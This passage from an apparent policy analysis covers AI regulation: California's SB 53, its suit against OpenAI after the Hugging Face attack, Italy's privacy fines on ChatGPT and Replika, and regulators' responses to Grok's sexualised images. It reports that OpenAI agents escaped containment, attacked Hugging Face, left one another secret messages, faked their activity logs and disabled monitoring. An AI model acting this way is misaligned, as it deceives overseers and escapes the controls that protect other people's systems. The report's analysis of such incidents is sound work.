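SB 53 does least about research. It provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, to support research that benefits the public and widen access to computing power. A consortium of 14 academics, technologists, union representatives and public-interest advocates is supposed to report on the cluster's cost, management and users by 1 January 2027. But this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it.

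In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said that the consortium still had no members because legislators had not provided the money. On 1 December StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) described a consortium preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs. The official report has to cover both subjects, so the state may have paid for the planning in the meantime. This is uncertain because the coalition was already researching the same questions itself.

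Even if the planning money has arrived, it would not buy any computers. Under the law, the consortium is to estimate what the cluster would cost and suggest who might pay. By early December there was no public report of money to build it. If the university hosts CalCompute, it may accept private donations, which could raise the same doubts about company influence as OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project. The law does not reserve any of the computing power for AI safety work.

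### No known SB 53 penalty

By early December 2026 there was no public report that Bonta had asked a court for a penalty under SB 53, though at least one group, an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, thought he had grounds to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If that is right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework as well as the duty to publish.

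A month earlier Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, had told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Legislators had little way of knowing, because much of the information goes confidentially to an office that has not yet produced its first annual summary.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. It announced the incident on 21 July.

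The emergency services office did not think SB 53 required a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later said the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

That is probably right for most of the definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring. They did so during a cybersecurity test, but the law exempts only tests designed to provoke the deception itself. The office could still reply that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That would be surprising, because the agents had just carried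 out a cyber-attack without supervision, although the law's threshold for catastrophe is very high.

### What the state alleges

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta still has to prove the complaint's allegations.

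One claim is under California's unfair competition law, which despite its name is mainly a consumer protection statute. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. But he says that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also accuses it of breaking its own internal policies.

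The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer or network connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to pay to protect themselves from it. To show that the danger continues, he lists other incidents, including access to a foreign government's health databases and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems. OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint.

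The nuisance claim seems less conventional than the deception claim. California courts have accepted nuisance claims over consumer products, and three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to clean up lead paint in homes. But that paint was already on the walls, while much of the danger from OpenAI's tests lies in what agents might do next. The deception claim will depend on how specific OpenAI's promises were, because a court is more likely to penalise a factual claim about containment than a general promise to take safety seriously.

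OpenAI's own warnings could help either side. Bonta says the company could have foreseen this attack because it has talked about AI-powered cyber-attacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI can answer that it never hid the risk.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiry. Bonta had served subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. He says OpenAI responded with blog posts, a "smattering" of other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If so, the state learned roughly how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but not enough to work out why.

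Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the danger, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the risky conduct, according to the complaint's title and Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

### Why Bonta used older laws

The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. An alleged breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because the unfair competition law treats a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice. SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, so Bonta did not have to choose between SB 53 and those laws.

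SB 53 is a poor basis for this suit for several reasons. To claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack, Bonta would have to overcome the emergency office's view that no report was due. The ban on false statements looks more promising, since the case is mainly about misleading the public, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework. OpenAI could argue that its assurances concerned ordinary cybersecurity, or that it made them in good faith. Finally, SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, but Bonta also wants court orders and the company's profits.

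States without a frontier AI law can also sue under older consumer laws. The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June over harms linked to ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports.

### How a $2,500 penalty can exceed $1 million

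Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau. That is the maximum under the unfair competition law. It is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

The California Attorney General's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*, describes these penalties as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition". The law does not precisely define an act, so a court may count the misleading messages a company sent or the people who received them, depending on the facts.

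Suppose an AI company emails one misleading statement about its safeguards to a million customers in California, and later loses control of its agents 80 times. The table shows the most the company could owe under different ways of counting violations.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum at $2,500 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| The statement, once | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
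| Each customer who received the statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Under SB 53, the same statement would most naturally count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The maximum under the older law exceeds that amount at the 401st customer. If the court held two defendants responsible, the figures in the table could double.

Judges can set the penalty well below $2,500 and must consider the seriousness of the conduct and the company's assets. The constitution also forbids excessive fines. The totals can still be large. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of the unfair competition law and a related false advertising law.

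This exposes OpenAI to larger penalties for its safety statements than for the escapes. If the court counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the penalty would be negligible for the company, but it could reach billions if the court counted the people who received misleading assurances. A developer planning its next test can't tell which figure to use for F in the deterrence condition. It can lower its exposure by promising less about safety, but that would not help Hugging Face.

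### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab had identified. He said most of the incidents were low in severity and had little or no effect. He added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

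The objection that OpenAI is being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the summer. But those disclosures are a better reason to investigate the other two companies than to drop this case, and the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission are already questioning Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

OpenAI had not responded to the complaint in court by 17 November, and there was no ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The filing is the latest known step. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was probably not due until mid-December.

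### What a court can do that guidance cannot

The suit gives Bonta a better way to get evidence. His lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath, and if the company refuses, they can ask the judge to compel it and impose sanctions. OpenAI can object to particular demands, but it no longer decides alone what is relevant. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research whom OpenAI let in after the attack had much less freedom. They agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, Mission Local reported, and what they left out is what Bonta most needs to investigate.

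A court can also order changes, such as requiring OpenAI to disconnect its test systems from the internet or have people watch its experiments. Guidance is only advice, but OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed such an order.

But courts usually act after the harm is done. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a contested case could take years, by which time OpenAI will have trained several new generations of models. The unfair competition law lets him seek an order against someone who only "proposes to engage" in a banned practice, but he would need to know about a dangerous test in advance, and SB 53 does not require developers to announce one.

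A judgment would bind only the defendants. If an appeal court ruled that reckless AI testing can be a public nuisance, other developers in California would have to take the ruling into account, but the parties may well settle before then, and a settlement creates no precedent. The judge would also have to decide what adequate containment means, and each side's experts would give a different answer. Published standards would help, and a court order that adopted one would make it binding on OpenAI. So the case may increase demand for good guidance, which SB 53 does not require anyone to write.

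The suit may also make companies less candid. OpenAI announced the July attack itself, and Bonta quotes its later disclosures against it, including research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise and a report that its agents had disabled monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less. A duty to report would reduce that temptation by making silence an offence too, but the emergency office read California's duty as not applying to the attack. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The simplest improvement would be to make developers report any escape from a test that reaches somebody else's computers, even if nobody is hurt.

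## Italy's data protection authority: fining chatbot makers under privacy law

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, also used a law older than the products involved. In early 2023, more than three years before California sued OpenAI, it blocked two American chatbots, Replika and ChatGPT. It later fined the makers of both, but a court has since annulled the larger fine.

### Why a privacy regulator acted first

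The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. Chatbots use personal data at every stage, because developers train them on web pages about real people, users type in details about themselves, and the answers may contain claims about individuals. The authority could therefore use the GDPR against chatbot makers before the AI Act entered into force in 2024.

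The authority also had investigators and could act unusually quickly. The GDPR lets data protection authorities temporarily stop a company from using personal data, and in an emergency the Italian authority's president can order this alone, before the investigation is finished. Because a chatbot has to process Italians' data to answer them, such an order in effect switches it off in Italy.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

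On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards, including those of 440 people in Italy. Ten days later the authority's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. The order also cited doubts about OpenAI's right to train on personal data, false statements ChatGPT made about people, and the lack of age checks.

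On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the block on nine conditions, which it lists in the later decision on the fine, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them. Among other things, it had to:

- explain publicly how it used personal data for training;
- let people object to this, whether or not they used ChatGPT;
- correct false information about people, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible;
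- ask users their age.

The other two conditions, with later deadlines, were a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign agreed with the authority.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven of the authority's requirements, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The claim was slightly overstated, since OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements. In September it told the authority that an outside company, Yoti, would check users' ages from identity documents or estimate them from selfies.

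Some of the improvements began before the block. In February 2023, OpenAI gave users an online form to opt out of having their data used for training, and it drafted a privacy risk assessment. But OpenAI confirmed that it gave people who did not use ChatGPT a way to object only after the authority intervened, and it had no age checks until then.

### What the €15 million was for

The authority decided on the fine on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It had three parts:

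- €9 million for launching ChatGPT without an established legal basis for training, without properly telling people about the training, and without age checks.
- €5.68 million for the information campaign. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview, advertisements in two papers and a web page without first agreeing them with the authority.
- €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Italian authority. OpenAI had told the Irish one instead, a day before it set up its Irish subsidiary.

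The total fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about €948 million. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, such as consent, a contract or its own "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against people's rights. The authority decided that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, because it had completed the first draft of its assessment almost three months later. The authority did not decide that training on personal data from the web was unlawful.

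The authority left two harder questions to the Irish Data Protection Commission because they concerned ongoing conduct: whether legitimate interest justifies the training, and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people break the GDPR's rule on accuracy. Even if the fine had survived, other developers would have learned little from it about either question.

### Why the court annulled the fine

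The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that operate across the EU. The authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead, and the others cooperate with it. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. Italy's authority opened sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

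The Italian authority sent Ireland the parts of the case about continuing conduct and kept those about breaches it considered finished. On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome held that the authority should have sent the whole case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge reasoned that a new EU establishment moves any pending case to the lead authority, and that only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. Otherwise, a court would have to examine the nature of each breach before knowing which authority could rule on it, and several authorities might divide one case between them, as had happened here.

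The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the judge took that word to mean it could also arise with finished ones. The judge called the opinion "soft law", meaning that it is not binding, but it helped decide a €15 million case.

The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, so the ruling does not clear the company. The annulment also removed an order to run a new six-month information campaign. OpenAI's appeal had already suspended that order, so the campaign never ran.

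The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court's reasoning on jurisdiction is unpersuasive and leaves a gap in enforcement for the launch period. The judge's rule is clear, and the 2019 opinion says that "any" pending case moves. But the rule lets a company under investigation change its regulator and send a nearly finished case back to an earlier stage. The Irish commission could in principle still act on the launch, but by March 2026 neither it nor any other European authority had published a final decision on that period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

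The Italian authority said in March that it could not consider an appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. The reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), and there has been no public report of an appeal since. The authority probably lost the case because it was too slow. If it had issued the fine within ten months of the block, it would have done so before Ireland took over.

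### Replika

Luka, a San Francisco company, makes Replika, a virtual companion that users can set up as a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. The authority blocked Replika on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT. Users could register with only a name, an email address and a gender. The chatbot could send sexual content to children and did not shut them out even when they stated their age. Luka later said its mobile app already had an age gate at the time, but the authority found no age checks.

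Luka promptly closed the service in Italy and spent the spring asking the authority to lift the block. On 22 June the authority agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. They included an age gate, a way to report inappropriate replies, and a cooling-off period to stop a child who had just been refused from entering another date of birth. Luka also promised not to offer sexual conversations in Italy.

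The authority opened sanction proceedings in February 2024, and Luka did not reply to the charges. The authority issued its decision on 10 April 2025. Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), the press release about the decision, reports a fine of €5 million and says the authority had opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out the full findings. When the authority blocked Replika, the chatbot's privacy policy mentioned consent and the needs of the service without linking either to a particular use of data. It gave no legal basis for developing the language model. Luka later corrected its list of legal bases in a policy dated four days before the authority charged the company.

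The age checks were still poor when the authority tested them again for the 2025 decision. A child could register with a false date of birth, enter the real one afterwards and keep the account. Users could get round the 24-hour cooling-off period with a private browser window and a second email address. If a user plainly stated that they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm that they were over 18. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults.

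Luka has challenged the decision in court, and no outcome is public. It may be able to use OpenAI's argument. In 2023 Luka told the authority that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead. The Italian authority kept the case because Luka did not give a company name or address, and a court would presumably want better evidence that the establishment existed.

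Delay could be a problem here too. Italy's highest court has upheld a ruling that the authority's twelve-month limit for deciding on a complaint is binding, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Siri case report privacy guarantor sanction out of time* (2026). The Replika decision came more than 13 months after the charges, but the authority opened that case without a complaint, so it is unclear whether the limit applies.

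### Whether the block or the fine changed the products

| | ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 30 March 2023 | 2 February 2023 |
| Conditions for return | 11 April 2023 | 22 June 2023 |
| Company reports main changes | 28 April 2023 | 14 July 2023 |
| Sanction proceedings | 26 January 2024 | 27 February 2024 |
| Fine | 2 November 2024 | 10 April 2025 |
| Time from block to fine | 19 months | 26 months |
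| Result in court | Annulled 18 March 2026 | No known outcome |

The authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its launch and fined OpenAI 23 months after the launch. It is less clear when to start counting for Replika, but its developer, Luka, had last updated the faulty privacy policy in July 2022, 33 months before the fine.

Nearly all the known changes followed the blocks. Garante Privacy itself wrote that the main ChatGPT breaches ended because of its emergency order, and Cross-Border Data Forum also credits the block. This fits the incentives, since a blocked company loses users and revenue every day until it complies, whereas these fines came long after the company had reported its main changes. The authority had in effect inverted the enforcement pyramid by starting with the most severe measure and negotiating afterwards.

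A regulator that blocks a service loses most of its leverage once the service returns. OpenAI ran its unsatisfactory information campaign after ChatGPT was back, and Luka's age checks still had obvious flaws two years after the block. The regulator can then use a fine to punish a company that breaks the promises it made to get the block lifted. More than a third of OpenAI's fine was for breaking such promises.

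### How much of the harm privacy law reaches

Privacy law covers only part of what can go wrong with a chatbot. In the Replika case, the authority was worried about children receiving sexual messages, but the GDPR has no rule on what a chatbot may say to a child. The authority instead reasoned that a service meant only for adults was collecting more data than it needed when it let children in. That was enough to require age checks, but it does little to protect lonely adults who come to depend on the chatbot.

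The objection is even stronger for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, a privacy regulator could have asked whether the agents had exposed personal data, but it would have had much less to say about why OpenAI lost control of them.

The GDPR covers a product's design as well as its privacy notice. It requires companies to build data protection into the design, which is how the authority could demand changes to registration. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board extended this approach to training in Opinion 28/2024, the first joint European guidance on AI models and personal data. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Developers may rely on legitimate interest if they need the data and people's rights do not outweigh that interest.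 If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can impose a fine or, in serious cases, order the developer to delete the model.

The opinion fills part of the gap in the ChatGPT decision, but leaves national authorities to decide each case. It does not make them general AI safety regulators. Privacy law works well for penalising careless use of people's data, but poorly for most other harms.

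### One country acting alone

Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks while people in France and Germany could still use it. A single market works badly when a product is legal in only some of its countries. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations in 2023. OpenAI complained that it had to answer many authorities at once, having started that year with fewer than 400 employees.

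OpenAI could have had a single lead regulator from the start if it had opened a genuine EU establishment before the launch. The other authorities responded to the Italian block by setting up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission later requested Opinion 28/2024 so that all the authorities would interpret the law in the same way. The AI Act goes further by giving the European Commission sole charge of general-purpose models.

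Coordination has not made enforcement quick, though. The task force took 13 months to publish a report, which contained only preliminary views. The Irish commission has had more success with negotiation. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. The commission has also taken X to court over training data. Both cases improved the companies' practices, but neither produced a penalty or a precedent that other developers could follow.

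The Court of Rome's ruling limits Italy's power to fine more than its power to block. Tribunale di Roma notes that the GDPR lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures to protect people, even when another country's authority has the lead. The Italian authority could therefore still block ChatGPT in an emergency. Its separate ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026.

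## The Grok image scandal: one harm before many regulators

Italy acted almost alone against ChatGPT in 2023. In January 2026, regulators in Asia, Europe and North America all faced the same harm within a few weeks, when users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to make people appear undressed. The product was much the same everywhere, so differences in how regulators responded mostly reflect their laws and powers.

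### What Grok produced

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made Grok and also owned X at the time. The chatbot had its own app and website, but X users could also tag the Grok account under somebody's photo and ask it to change the picture. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to show women in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses. Grok posted the results as public replies, which the victims could see. Some of the people pictured were children.

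The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in those eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could change it by a fifth in either direction. The group did not examine users' prompts, so it could not tell how many images were altered photos of real people and how many Grok had invented.

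Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an estimate and "at least" makes it sound too certain. She is more persuasive when she argues that X had prepared little. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. None of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

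### Who acted, and when

The table counts days from 1 January 2026, when reports of the images were spreading.

| Authority | Legal basis | First major step | Days | Heaviest sanction | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | 2020 regulation on online services | Block, 10 January | 9 | Block | Restored access on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act | Block, 11 January | 10 | Block | Restored access, 23 January |
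| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Investigation, 12 January | 11 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; court-ordered blocking | Narrowed the case, 14 October |
| California attorney general | Unfair competition law and laws on sexual images | Investigation, 14 January | 13 | $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law | Cease-and-desist letter, 16 January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation, 26 January | 25 | 6% of worldwide turnover | Case pending, 3 December |
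| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | Investigation, 3 February | 33 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Investigation opened |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR | Inquiry, 17 February | 47 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Inquiry opened |

Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok when Ofcom opened its investigation, as Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* noted. Neither country needed a court's permission to block it. Malaysia's regulator had first sent the companies two notices and decided from their replies that the companies relied too heavily on users to report bad images. The Philippines also blocked Grok for about a week in mid-January.

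People in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok despite the blocks, either through its account on X, where the images had spread, or with a virtual private network. Both governments restored access after the companies promised safeguards, and Indonesia said it could block Grok again if they broke that promise.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later. It sent its first binding information requests the following week (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom has to decide whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and removed it quickly. It is not trying to establish whether each image was illegal.

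In February, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would use accounts and devices it controlled to examine X and Grok over two months (Digital Policy Alert (2026)). This gave Ofcom a source of evidence that did not depend on X's answers. In December, the European AI Office still lacked such an independent source in its cases against model developers.

In October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some unverified accounts could see pornographic material that X was supposed to hide from them, and that X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on the fault, which had little to do with the reports about Grok, and kept its resources for the duties on illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke those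 duties, it must issue a provisional notice and let X reply before making a final decision.

On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened its case. The case is based on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission also widened a 2023 investigation into how X recommends posts (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*).

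Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. X could argue that Grok is a separate product and did not belong in its risk reports. Vergnolle wants the Commission to settle the point, because self-assessment achieves little if a platform can choose which of its services to assess.

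Privacy regulators had less difficulty with this distinction. The Information Commissioner's Office is investigating whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful images, both in building Grok and in running it. Those questions apply whether a user posted the picture or kept it. Ireland's commission took the EU case because X has its European base in Dublin. Italy's authority issued only a warning about Grok and similar services, on 8 January.

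In the United States, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and demanded two days later that it stop creating and distributing the images. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking for stronger safeguards. The letter has no legal force, but the attorneys general who signed it can sue.

### What X changed, and under which pressure

X made its changes in three steps.

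- At the start of January, it warned that anyone who used Grok "to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as for uploading it, Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. This put the responsibility on users and left the tool as it was.
- On 9 January, it limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, a step that RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes. Ofcom had given X until that day to explain itself.
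- On 14 January, it said it would stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes, and would block such images in places where they are illegal. Bonta had announced his investigation earlier that day. Ofcom had opened its case two days before, and the first blocks were four days old.

The last change was the most important. However, it did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report that BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) summarises. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. The prompts differed between rounds, so the fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of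 improvement.

Nobody outside the company can say which regulator prompted the change of 14 January, because several acted within five days. On 9 January three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which could have cost Musk more than most fines. X's promise to block images "where it's illegal" suggests that legal risk mattered, but does not show which country's law mattered most.

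It is also unclear whether the blocks caused X to change Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access after X tightened its controls, but X had announced the main change before either country did so and may have made it for other reasons. The age-check fault in Britain is a much clearer case of cause and effect, because Ofcom described a specific defect to X and X corrected it at once, although that defect was not the one that had caused the scandal.

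### Why the law on user posts missed part of the harm

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and services where users encounter one another's posts. If someone asks Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photo and Grok posts the picture as a reply, other users can see it, so X's duties on illegal content apply. If the same person makes the picture in Grok's own app and saves it to a phone, those duties do not apply, because no other user has seen it and Grok did not find it through a search.

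Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could only consider whether xAI had proper age checks, under a separate part of the Act on pornography. The Act does not cover chatbots at all if they cannot produce pornography, do not search the web and do not let users share anything with each other. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, cut off the standalone service, but the Grok account on X kept working.

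British lawmakers have dealt with the gap partly through criminal law. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one or ask for one. Parliament had passed that law in 2025, so the scandal can only have hastened its start. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences of making or supplying nudification tools, software that produces fake nude images of people. When ministers were planning this ban, Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* reported doubts about whether it would cover a general-purpose system like Grok.

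The criminal offences apply to people who make or request the images, but they give Ofcom no new power over a chatbot's design. In February the government also promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content.

European law had a different gap. The Digital Services Act covered Grok because xAI had built it into a very large platform, but Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the Act did not cover a small nudification app with no platform attached. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law" and that an amendment to the AI Act, already before the legislature, was an opportunity to fill it.

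### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned two kinds of AI system from the European market. One makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other makes child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the ban's conditions, which matter because almost any image generator could produce such material if someone tried hard enough.

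A company breaks the ban if its system is meant to make this material. It also breaks the ban if the material is both a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and available to users without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light. An ordinary user breaks the ban only by using an AI system to make this material.

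Grok as it was in early January would very probably have failed the test for nude images, since users needed only a photo and a short prompt, and the company knew what was happening. A developer should pass if its safeguards fail once against an elaborate trick and it then repairs them. Bikini pictures are harder to judge because the article refers to "intimate parts" and does not mention swimwear or underwear, in which Grok put many of its victims. The Commission's guidelines could clarify this, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

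The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than double the ceiling for breaches by providers of general-purpose models. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a nudification app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. The authorities can still order such an app off the market, but its owner may be anonymous and outside Europe, so both the fine and the order may be hard to enforce.

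National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. A case about Grok would go to the AI Office, because one corporate group makes both the model and the chatbot. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop people finding the apps. This is a sensible place to start, because people reach the apps of hundreds of small companies mainly through a few large ones.

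A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but the figure shows how much enforcement remains.

### How quickly each method worked

Blocking was the fastest response. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about ten days of the reports spreading, which put immediate pressure on the company. But people lost access to the whole chatbot, including its lawful uses, and could still find the images on X. The governments also had to judge whether the promised safeguards were good enough, and Reuters tests later in January suggest they were still poor.

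Ofcom and the Commission opened investigations almost as quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom was still gathering evidence nine months after it began, and by early December there was no public sign of a provisional finding from either. The Commission had investigated X for two years before fining it €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the Digital Services Act, including misleading blue checkmarks. Its case against Meta over scam advertisements took from April 2024 to December 2026 to reach preliminary findings, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

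There are good reasons for some of the delay. X is challenging the €120 million fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A hurried decision on Grok would be easier to overturn, and the Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI on procedural grounds. But X has gone almost a year without learning whether it broke the law, and other companies have had no ruling to guide them.

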